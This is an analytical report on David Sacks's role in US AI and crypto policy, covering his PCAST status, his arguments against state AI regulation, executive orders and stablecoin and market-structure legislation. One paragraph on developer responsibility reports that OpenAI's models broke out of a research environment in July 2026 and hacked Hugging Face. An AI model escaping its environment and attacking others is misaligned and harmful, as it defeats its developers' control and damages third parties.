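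Other members serve as special government employees, whom the government expects to give independent judgment. Section 208 covers them, but they can take part in industry-wide matters that affect their outside employer as one company among many. This exemption does not extend to shares they own in that employer. They can also get a waiver under section 208(b)(3) if the appointing official certifies that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. That test is easier for a rich investor to meet than the one Sacks faced as czar, because the financial interest need not be small. These members usually file confidential disclosures, so the public may learn less about Sacks's finances now than it did before.

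Sacks is more likely a special government employee, as the outside members were in 2019, than a representative, though no public document confirms this. The president chose him as an individual, not to speak for an outside group, and as co-chair he can request information from federal agencies. At least one reporter took his March interview to mean that the 130-day limit no longer applied to him, which would be true if he were a representative.

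If he is a special government employee, the limit still applies but should rarely matter. A new title wouldn't obviously reset the count, since the statute concerns how long a person serves. But his days as czar would have dropped out of the 365-day period week by week from late March, freeing more days than he is likely to need for a council that meets every few months. The limit could matter again if he went back to advising the White House several days a week.

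It is also unclear whether his waivers still cover him. Warrington wrote the crypto waiver for Sacks's work as Special Advisor, and the White House does not seem to have published a new one for the council. He may not need one for a report on science education, but he probably would for advice on AI chip exports or stablecoin rules if he still holds investments that those policies affect. Agencies must release waivers under both parts of section 208 to anyone who asks (Campaign Legal Center, 2025). A waiver for his council work would also settle his status, since a representative would not need one.

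## What Sacks argues about AI policy

Whatever the doubts about Sacks's legal position, his opinions on AI are public, and they have changed little since he entered government. They amount to an argument with five premises:

1. The United States is in a race with China and leads by only months.
2. Fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies down.
3. Developers, not the government, should answer for the safety of their models.
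4. Fears of catastrophe are a "panic" that large companies use to win rules that burden smaller rivals.
5. Exports of American technology strengthen the American lead.

Sacks concludes that Congress should override most state AI laws without creating an AI regulator, and that American companies should sell to most of the world outside China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and Sacks's most frequent opponent, shares his concern about China but disagrees with nearly all the rest of his argument.

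### 1. A lead of months

In June 2026, Sacks said the US was only six to nine months ahead of China in AI and could lose that lead by overregulating (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A year earlier, he had put the gap at three to six months (CIO Dive). The White House later explained that the earlier estimate referred to AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind (TrendForce, *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*).

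By Sacks's own estimates, the American lead in models grew during a year in which California and New York passed laws on frontier AI. Those laws had hardly taken effect, so this doesn't prove that such laws are harmless. But he drew the same conclusion from both figures, so his argument seems to depend less on the exact size of the lead than on his belief that a country that falls behind will struggle to catch up. He told Hugh Hewitt that the biggest ecosystems win technology races because developers who build on one platform rarely leave it.

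The main difficulty with this premise is that China also regulates AI. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, pointed out that Chinese rules on data labeling and on marking AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. Since 2023, China has also required companies to register public chatbots with the authorities and pass a security assessment. Sacks answers that China "will not adopt the same constraints" that Anthropic proposes for the US. He may be right about tests for catastrophic risk, but Chinese developers still face legal limits on what they can release.

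### 2. Fifty sets of rules

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of causing a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). A large company can hire lawyers to follow the rules of 50 states, while a start-up may have trouble with three. Because developers usually release one model for the whole country, the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone.

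Congress has not passed a comparable federal law, so blocking the state laws would remove most of the existing rules. Kahn repeats a quip by computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn adds that this became less true when California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, but is still true at the federal level.

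Sacks replies that he wants one national standard, not an absence of rules. In a December 2025 post on X, he tried to reassure people worried about child safety, local communities, creators and censorship. He wrote that states could still enforce their general laws protecting children and that preemption would not force a town to accept a data center. These assurances address many common complaints about AI, but they don't help people who want state laws regulating the developers of the most capable models, because those are the laws he most wants to override.

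### 3. Who answers for safety

On 13 September 2026 Amodei told CBS that the AI industry had "lied" about risks and that "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Sacks replied on the same network a day later that AI developers are responsible for ensuring their technology is safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also asked why AI companies would need the government's permission to slow down, and Bolt (2026) treated this question as decisive in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*.

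A single company needs no permission to pause its own training. OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks after its models broke out of a research environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In August, some of its largest training runs were still on hold, Kahn reported. The case supports Sacks in that OpenAI acted without a regulator, but it did so only after its models had harmed another company.

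Competition is a harder problem for Sacks. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to those that don't. Rivals that agree to slow down together could face antitrust challenges, so they might well need the federal government's permission. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubted that the industry should police itself, or that Amodei should set the pace when Anthropic was winning the race.

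Sacks distrusts industry bodies as well. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that in August he called proposed voluntary standards a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI". FINRA is the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. He feared that voluntary standards and tests would become compulsory and shut out open models, which anyone can download and run. Under his approach, the remaining checks on a careless developer are damage to its reputation, loss of customers and lawsuits.

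### 4. Panic and regulatory capture

Sacks told CBS that he thinks fears of AI harming people are "becoming a panic". He had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own benefit, for example by supporting rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. A month later, he blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

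Sacks claims that catastrophe is unlikely and that people who warn of it profit from doing so. According to Fortune (2025), he supports the first claim by arguing that the market is moving away from a single all-powerful AI. Several companies compete closely, free open-source models keep any of them from a monopoly, and start-ups build specialized products on top of general models. This is a decent argument against one company dominating the technology, but several competing companies could each build a system that they can't control, and competition might make them more careless. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar also told PBS that people who warn of the worst outcomes do not necessarily think them likely. Arguing that those outcomes are improbable is therefore not enough to answer the warnings.

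The second claim has more support, some of it from people who are not his allies. Lowe Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. In Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport accused AI executives of misleading the public with their warnings. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, did not want to leave the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI, but thought Trump was a fool for saying that no rules were needed.

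Noah's position shows a gap in Sacks's reasoning. If large companies are trying to capture regulation, Congress could write the rules without them, or apply the rules only to them. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Sacks's reply is mostly practical. He argues that heavy rules, whatever their intent, end up helping companies with large legal departments, but that depends on what the rules are.

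### 5. Exports

Sacks's spokeswoman told the New York Times that he "wants the entire American tech stack to win", a phrase that emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025) ridiculed. The "stack" is everything from the chips to the applications that run on them. Sacks supports exporting it with the ecosystem argument he gave Hewitt. If a data center in Abu Dhabi runs on Nvidia chips, its engineers learn Nvidia's software, and Huawei will find it harder to sell there later.

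However, Sacks thinks the American lead is longest in chips. In Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, he put Nvidia a year and a half to two years ahead of Huawei. Exporting chips could give away part of this lead to protect the smaller one in models, particularly if some of the chips end up in China. Sacks argued in June 2025 that smuggling was easy to prevent because advanced chips ship in server racks that weigh about two tons and inspectors can count them. The next month, Fortune (2025) summarized a Financial Times investigation that found smugglers had taken $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China, a small part of Nvidia's sales but a lot of hardware to go undetected.

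He also says that if America refuses to sell AI chips, Huawei will sell its own. This argument is stronger over the long term than it was in 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, fewer than half the 500,000 in Sacks's deal with the United Arab Emirates.

Foreign buyers must also trust that Washington won't cut them off. In June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to Kahn, the restriction helped prompt the British government to study what losing American AI would cost its economy. If other customers become as nervous, they may look for a second supplier, which Sacks hopes to prevent.

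### What the position produced

#### The AI Action Plan

Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former venture capitalist, spent six months producing the AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure and international policy. The plan recommends loosening regulation, building more data centers and supplying the energy to run them, and exporting to approved countries while limiting China's access. It also recommends steps to keep ideological bias out of the language models that the government uses.

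The plan lists tasks for federal agencies and has no force over companies or states by itself. It recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money. Its safety proposals are more cautious than Sacks's usual statements. It calls for a Commerce Department center to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and it supports research into how AI systems reach their decisions. It also suggests using location checks on advanced chips, a sign that its drafters may have been more concerned about smuggling than he was.

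#### The December 2025 order

Republicans in Congress had tried preemption before Trump did. In the spring of 2025, the House passed a ten-year freeze on the enforcement of state AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee then proposed a version that would deny money from a $500 million broadband program to states that enforced AI rules. CIO Dive reported criticism "from all sides", and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Supporters tried again that autumn to add it to the annual defense bill, but lawmakers left it out.

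Trump turned to an executive order. *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* described a leaked draft that would have given Sacks "immense influence over setting AI policy". The order Trump signed on 11 December 2025 gave him a smaller role, mainly advising others.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one relies on indirect pressure. Besides setting up the Justice Department's task force to sue states, Trump told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways existing federal law might override state rules.

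Finally, he told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a recommendation for Congress, but not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, most data center questions, or how state governments buy and use AI. Those exceptions match much of what Sacks had promised on X a few days earlier.

#### The March 2026 framework

The White House published the resulting national policy framework on 20 March 2026 as a set of recommendations to Congress, not a bill. It recommends that Congress protect children online, shield households from higher electricity bills caused by data centers, prevent government censorship through AI, and train workers. It would let the courts decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted works. It opposes a new federal AI regulator and would leave oversight to existing agencies.

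The framework would preempt state regulation of AI model development, but states would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection and their control over zoning. It would also stop states from penalizing a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's view that developers should answer for safety. If a model helps a criminal carry out a cyberattack, a state might want a court to decide whether the developer is responsible.

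Sacks told Bloomberg that month that he was "willing and happy to work with Democrats" on a bill, but Congress still had not passed one by early December. State laws therefore remain in force unless a court blocks them, and the administration is left with lawsuits and funding conditions. (Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models came after Sacks had left the czar post.)

The November elections made Sacks's version of preemption less likely. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the debate to move toward a federal "floor, not a ceiling". Under a floor, Congress sets minimum rules and states can add stricter ones. Sacks wants a ceiling because a floor would leave companies with 50 sets of state rules plus a federal one.

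### Opposition from the right

Many Republicans also oppose preemption, mostly out of concern for children, jobs and local control. Michael Toscano, who works on technology and family policy at the conservative Institute for Family Studies, has pressed for stronger protection of children from AI products. He has also argued that a populist movement makes no sense if it shuts ordinary people out of such an important decision. Sacks can point to the child-safety exceptions in the December order, but they don't address Toscano's complaint that voters are shut out, and many of those voters elected Trump because they distrusted powerful companies.

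Fortune (2026) reported that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called for more limits on data center construction in December 2025. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) described hostility in both parties to the administration's plans. He thought the industry's new campaign group had "missed" with its first target, Alex Bores, a New York Democrat running for Congress. Fortune wrote in a May 2026 headline that much of Trump's own movement favored AI regulation.

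Sacks has warned that the US could lose the AI race because of public pessimism about the technology. Fortune cited a survey in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Sacks blames AI executives for frightening people. He may be partly right, but parents can worry about chatbots, and families about their electricity bills, without hearing warnings from Anthropic.

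### The disputes of 2026

#### Government ownership

Sacks told one interviewer that the biggest danger of AI was that government would use it to "surveil us, control us, censor us", according to Benzinga. In another interview, quoted in The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*, he warned of "Orwellian AI", which lies to its users and rewrites history for whoever holds power.

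On 5 June 2026, Sacks responded on X to Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to give the government half of the big AI companies. He wrote that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax" on executives who had scared the public with talk of mass job losses. He then warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and might leave the US with a Chinese-style social credit system (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

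Later the same day, Trump showed growing interest in the idea Sacks had publicly attacked, telling reporters that he was discussing with AI companies how "pieces could be given to the American public". According to Ma, officials had held early talks with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others about companies handing over shares voluntarily and paying the returns to households.

His objection is stronger against Sanders than against Trump. Sanders wanted the government to be able to block company decisions, and an official could abuse that power. Shares that only paid dividends would not give anyone control over what a chatbot tells its users. Still, Sacks's critics should share his worry that a government that profits from AI companies has a reason to be lenient with them.

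#### The "DMV for AI"

In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that several people had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Sacks called the idea "hubristic" and repeated his accusation of regulatory capture. Anthropic's communications chief denied that Amodei had said this.

Amodei then defended Anthropic in a long post on X. He wrote that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favor smaller ones, often by exempting companies with low revenue or low spending on training. He added that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and that companies would have to regain that trust by delivering the benefits they had promised.

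Sacks answered that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments that license American drivers and are known for long queues. He argued that models would wait in line for testing and approval while China moved ahead. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

Kahn, who covered the exchange for Fortune, replied that most people are glad that drivers need licenses. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and the US won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. These comparisons show that an industry can be both regulated and competitive, but they leave out delay, which is the stronger half of Sacks's argument. If the American lead is six to nine months, a three-month wait for approval would use up a third to a half of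 it. However, a company can keep developing its next model while it waits to release the last one, so the actual loss would probably be smaller.

#### A resignation and a draft bill

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September and publicly accused AI companies of racing toward superintelligence that improves itself, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. His post drew more than 115 million views. A few days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development. Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

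The timing is the best evidence for this theory, but other facts count against it. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an employee's accusation that it was risking everyone's life would be an odd way to promote the company. According to the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended) echoed Coxon's concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution. Amodei may simply have used the attention that Coxon attracted.

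Sacks had a better case in October, when an AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked to the press. The draft classified a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Sacks objected that this threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

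The arithmetic supports Sacks because computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies each year. California's 2025 law had also set its threshold ten times higher. Congress could fix the problem by raising the threshold regularly or by exempting companies with little revenue. In a much milder comment than his talk of a DMV, Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

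Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the company had turned its published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, was not satisfied with this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought Anthropic was ready to accept a compromise that he would reject. The company's behavior therefore looks less like a clever plan to burden its rivals with rules than Sacks suggests, though a company that writes the first draft of its own regulation invites that suspicion.

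#### Amodei's November proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for five kinds of rules on frontier AI companies. He argued that the size of the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. According to Parekh, the most novel idea is a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their own successors. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

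Sacks's earlier objections apply to much of this. His August warning about China applies even more to a speed limit than to a testing agency, because a speed limit is meant to cause delay. His October complaint about thresholds would apply again if the limit covered small companies. But his September question, why companies need Washington's permission to slow down, is somewhat weaker now that Anthropic has begun slowing down without it. Amodei wants Congress to make a rule for competitors that have not slowed down. To answer that request on its merits, Sacks would have to show that those competitors will slow down when they should without a rule, or that they will never need to.

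## What the change meant for crypto policy

Sacks's departure from the White House mattered more for crypto policy than for AI policy. He can argue about AI just as well on a podcast, but he left during negotiations over the crypto industry's most important bill, which would divide oversight of digital assets between two federal regulators.

### What he did as czar

Trump signed his first crypto order on 23 January 2025, the same day as the order that re-established PCAST. According to Fox Business, the crypto order promoted American leadership in digital assets and banned work on a central bank digital currency, a digital dollar that the Federal Reserve would issue. It also created the working group that Sacks chaired and gave it 180 days to propose rules for the industry. The group also had to consider whether the government should keep a stock of digital assets.

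On 6 March, Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve and a separate stockpile for other digital assets. The reserve started with bitcoin the government had taken in criminal and civil forfeiture cases, which the Treasury may not sell. The government can buy more only if the purchases cost taxpayers nothing. Sacks, who had sold his own bitcoin by then, compared the reserve to a "digital Fort Knox" and estimated that the government owned about 200,000 bitcoin. In practice, the order mostly stopped the government from selling its bitcoin, and a later president could reverse it with another order.

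The working group published its report in July 2025. One recommendation was that Congress let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates markets in futures and similar contracts, supervise trading in digital assets that are not securities. That proposal became the central idea of the bill that was unfinished when Sacks left.

Some accounts give Sacks too much credit. DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down* says he "oversaw" the appointment of new commissioners at the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock and bond markets. But Trump announced Paul Atkins as his choice for the SEC on 4 December 2024, the day before he announced Sacks. Sacks may have had a say in the appointment of Michael Selig, who took over the CFTC about a year later.

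The new regulators changed a lot without any new law. SEC enforcement actions against the industry fell by 60 percent in 2025, according to a count by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research cited in DL News. Sacks told Fox Business that his "personal favorite" among the administration's changes was the defunding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which he considered the industry's most aggressive enforcer, though formally he made neither that decision nor the SEC's.

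### The GENIUS Act

Sacks had a clearer part in the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law that Trump signed on 18 July 2025. Wyde credits him with coordinating the White House's position while Congress considered the bill. The Senate had passed it by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor.

A stablecoin issuer takes a customer's dollar, gives them a token meant to stay worth one dollar, and promises to exchange it for a dollar later. The issuer invests the money, often in short-term government debt, and keeps the interest. If holders suspect that the issuer can't pay everyone, each has a reason to cash in before the others, as in a bank run.

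The act tries to prevent this by setting conditions for anyone who issues stablecoins in the United States:

- An issuer needs approval from a federal or state regulator. Issuers with more than $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding generally come under federal supervision.
- It must hold at least one dollar of safe assets, such as cash, bank deposits or short-term Treasury debt, for every dollar of stablecoins.
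- It must publish the makeup of its reserves every month. An accounting firm examines the figures, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify them.
- It must publish a clear procedure for redeeming tokens.
- It must follow the laws against money laundering and be able to freeze tokens when a lawful order requires it.
- It may not pay holders interest, or suggest that the government insures or guarantees the tokens.

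If an issuer goes bankrupt, stablecoin holders have priority over its other creditors.

These rules do not take effect until 18 January 2027, according to a related item in EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). When Sacks left, DL News put the stablecoin market at more than $315 billion, over 20 percent larger than when the act passed. The prospect of clear rules may well have encouraged companies and customers, but the act's safeguards can't have caused that growth, since no issuer had to follow them yet.

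The ban on interest applies to a stablecoin's issuer, but a crypto exchange can offer its customers "rewards" for holding the same stablecoin, which to the customer look much like interest. Banks worry that people will move their deposits into stablecoins for the rewards. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had dropped proposed limits on rewards from its rule, and that the American Bankers Association had criticized the decision.

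### The unfinished bill

For most digital assets other than stablecoins, American law does not clearly settle which agency is in charge. A company may sell a new token to raise money, in which case the token looks like a share and falls under the SEC. Years later, people may trade the same token with no company behind it, much as they trade gold. The CFTC can pursue fraud in that market, but it has no general power to supervise the exchanges where the token itself trades. The difference matters to the industry because issuers of securities must register them or qualify for an exemption, and usually must disclose much more to investors.

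The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, would set in law how the SEC and the CFTC divide oversight of crypto. The Senate version ran to more than 600 pages and would have given most of the oversight to the CFTC, by far the smaller agency, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Critics told NPR that the industry wanted a small regulator in order to escape close scrutiny, which crypto executives denied.

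The better argument for the bill is that its rules would last. The SEC was aggressive toward crypto under Biden and became friendly under Trump, and it could change again under the next president. Wyde noted in March that the SEC had recently declared 17 crypto assets not to be securities, but a future commission could revisit that view. Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the exchange Coinbase, said in August that the bill would make the administration's progress "durable into the future", as quoted in IANS's *Tech leaders rally behind Trump’s crypto push* (2026). Opponents objected to that permanence because they thought the rules were too lenient, and a law would be much harder to undo than an agency's decision.

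The House passed its version in July 2025, while Sacks was czar. In January 2026 Coinbase opposed the Senate's draft, and Sacks publicly rebuked the company. In March, according to Wyde, he brokered a compromise between bankers and crypto executives on stablecoin rewards. He left the same month, before the Senate Banking Committee had voted on the bill. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican who supported it, was warning that if it did not advance by May, Congress might not seriously consider crypto legislation again for years.

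The full Senate did not vote until 15 September, and then only on whether to end debate on a motion to take up the bill. Ending debate required 60 votes, and supporters got 49, with 50 against. EconoTimes reported that every Democrat who voted, both independents and four Republicans were opposed. Even if all 53 Republicans had voted yes, supporters would have needed seven votes from outside the party.

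A gap of 11 votes looks too wide for Sacks to have closed if he had stayed. The industry lost an experienced negotiator when he left, and he had helped to pass the GENIUS Act with Democratic votes. But that bill was narrower, and the Senate passed it well before an election year. Many Democrats also objected to the Trump family's own crypto businesses, and Sacks, as one of Trump's advisers, was badly placed to settle that complaint.

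The bill was still pending in early November, and supporters do not appear to have forced another vote by early December. All unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 (Daodu, 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*). To pass it before then, supporters would need 60 votes in the Senate and then the House's agreement to the Senate's changes, all within about four weeks. Otherwise they would have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. A new bill could still pass, but probably with stricter terms than the industry wanted in September.

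### Who took over the work

The White House did not name a new crypto czar, and Patrick Witt stayed on for the next six months as executive director of its crypto council, the President's Council of Advisers on Digital Assets, which is separate from PCAST. Wyde had reported in March that he would stay. Bo Hines held the job before Witt, until he left in August 2025 for Tether, a stablecoin issuer.

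By September 2026, Witt was the president's "top cryptocurrency adviser", according to *Trump adviser warns time running out on crypto bill* (Mueller, 2026). Days before the vote, he told Mueller that it could be Congress's last chance to pass the bill. He had probably been doing much of the detailed work already. *Patrick Witt steps down as director of White House crypto council secretariat* (Hong, 2026) reported that he had overseen the Senate negotiations and reviewed plans to expand the bitcoin reserve. Wyde thought the real loss in March was Sacks's "direct line to the President", which Witt would not automatically inherit.

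Witt left too, in October, a month after the bill stalled. Law360 confirmed his departure in *White House Crypto Aide Exits Role*. According to Hong, his temporary assignment had ended, and the White House had not announced a successor. It does not appear to have named one since.

The January 2025 order also reserved the chair of the working group for the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, the office Sacks gave up. By December 2026, the White House had no crypto czar and no publicly named director of its crypto council, and under that order the working group had no chair. Policy work continued because regulators were writing the stablecoin rules and Congress had the CLARITY Act, but the White House lacked a prominent official whose main job was to advance both.

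### What PCAST can do about crypto

Sacks's seat on PCAST does not fill that gap. The council advises on science and technology, while the main disputes in crypto policy are about financial regulation: who may hold customers' money, what a token's issuer must disclose, and whether an exchange may pay rewards. Congress, the SEC, the CFTC, the Treasury and the banking regulators decide these questions. PCAST has no vote in their decisions and no right to see a draft rule before the public does.

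Sacks can ask the council to study crypto, and some questions would suit its members. For example, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the digital signatures that protect bitcoin. A PCAST report on when that might happen, and how the government should protect its own bitcoin, would be useful. Congress has already heard from both sides on whether the CFTC or the SEC should supervise a token, so a report on that question would add little.

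Some council members know the crypto industry well. Fred Ehrsam co-founded Coinbase and later Paradigm, an investment firm that specializes in crypto, and Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm is also a large crypto investor. They could help Sacks produce a well-informed report, but critics would have good reason to point out its authors' financial interests in crypto.

Crypto companies also have more direct ways to be heard than PCAST. On 19 August 2026, executives from Coinbase, Robinhood, Kraken, Gemini and other companies joined Trump at the White House before the first meeting of the CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee. Like PCAST, the committee can only advise, but it advises an agency that writes financial rules. IANS reported what seven of the executives said and didn't mention Sacks or PCAST, though Sacks may have been there. A company with a complaint about a CFTC rule has little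 reason to take it to a science council when it can speak to the CFTC's own committee or to the president.

Neither PCAST nor Sacks as its co-chair appears to have published a recommendation on crypto between March and early December 2026. He may have given advice in private, but when he described his new job to Bloomberg in March, he mentioned AI but not crypto.

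## His influence on AI policy after leaving the White House

There is good evidence that Sacks changed a presidential decision on AI, though not on crypto, after he gave up the czar's job. In May 2026 he helped stop an executive order hours before Trump was due to sign it, then helped shorten a review period in the version Trump signed in June. His effect on the September decisions is much harder to identify.

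No law or presidential order gave Sacks formal authority over any of this, so his influence can be seen only in other people's decisions. Crediting him with one of Trump's decisions should require evidence that Trump was heading another way, that Sacks reached him, and that Trump then moved toward what Sacks wanted and probably would not have done so otherwise. The last point is the hardest to show, because Trump dislikes regulation himself and heard similar advice from other people. Most of the accounts also come from unnamed sources. Sacks's allies have a reason to play up his role, and officials who lost an argument may find it easier to blame him than the president.

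### The June order

The order began with Mythos, an Anthropic model so capable at hacking that the company limited its release. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that by 4 May officials were considering having the Pentagon test the models that federal, state and local governments use. A day later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a New York Times report of a broader plan to give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, seemed to want more oversight. In Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he spoke of releasing models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

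Sacks had left the czar's job less than six weeks earlier. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* listed his departure among the causes of the shift, along with Mythos and public concern about AI. Mythos would have alarmed officials whoever was czar, so his departure can't fully explain the shift. But he was no longer on staff to object during the drafting, and he intervened only at the last moment.

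SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the White House shared a draft with companies late on Tuesday 19 May. On Wednesday it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

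Trump spoke with Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk denied this on X, writing that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign the order. An official quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly warned, as he also argues in public, that a voluntary review could in effect become a license, slow American companies and help China.

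Tech Policy Press reported that Sacks had dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", the most quoted line of the episode. The words probably aren't his, since Axios attributed them to an unnamed source who was explaining why Trump had delayed the signing.

#### What changed in the text

Trump signed the order privately on 2 June, 12 days after the canceled ceremony. Most of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, deals with the government's own defenses against hackers who use AI. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can find and fix software weaknesses.

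Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to create classified tests of what AI models can do in a cyberattack and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access to it, and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will also get early access.

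Frazier and Rozenshtein described a leaked copy of the May draft. The lobbying firm BGR, in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), compared the draft with the signed order. The two versions were very close:

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Section 3(c) gives no authority for it | Same wording |
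| Agency that decides which models qualify | NSA | NSA |
| Early access for the government | 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Head of the clearinghouse | Treasury | Treasury |
| Commerce Department's part in the framework | None | Consulting role |

News reports disagree on whether the draft asked for "up to" or "at least" 90 days. Either way, the shorter period is the main difference.

A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day window, a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one, and a scope limited to advanced models (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Only the window clearly dates from after his call, since the May draft was already voluntary and applied only to covered frontier models. Sacks may have won those points earlier or defended them in the final talks. Days before the canceled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures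 on the pro-Trump right had pushed the other way, urging the president to require tests of advanced models.

According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. That may be too optimistic, because under the order the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", although several news reports describe them as the period before its public release. If those partners then need a few weeks to fix their systems, the public will wait longer than 30 days.

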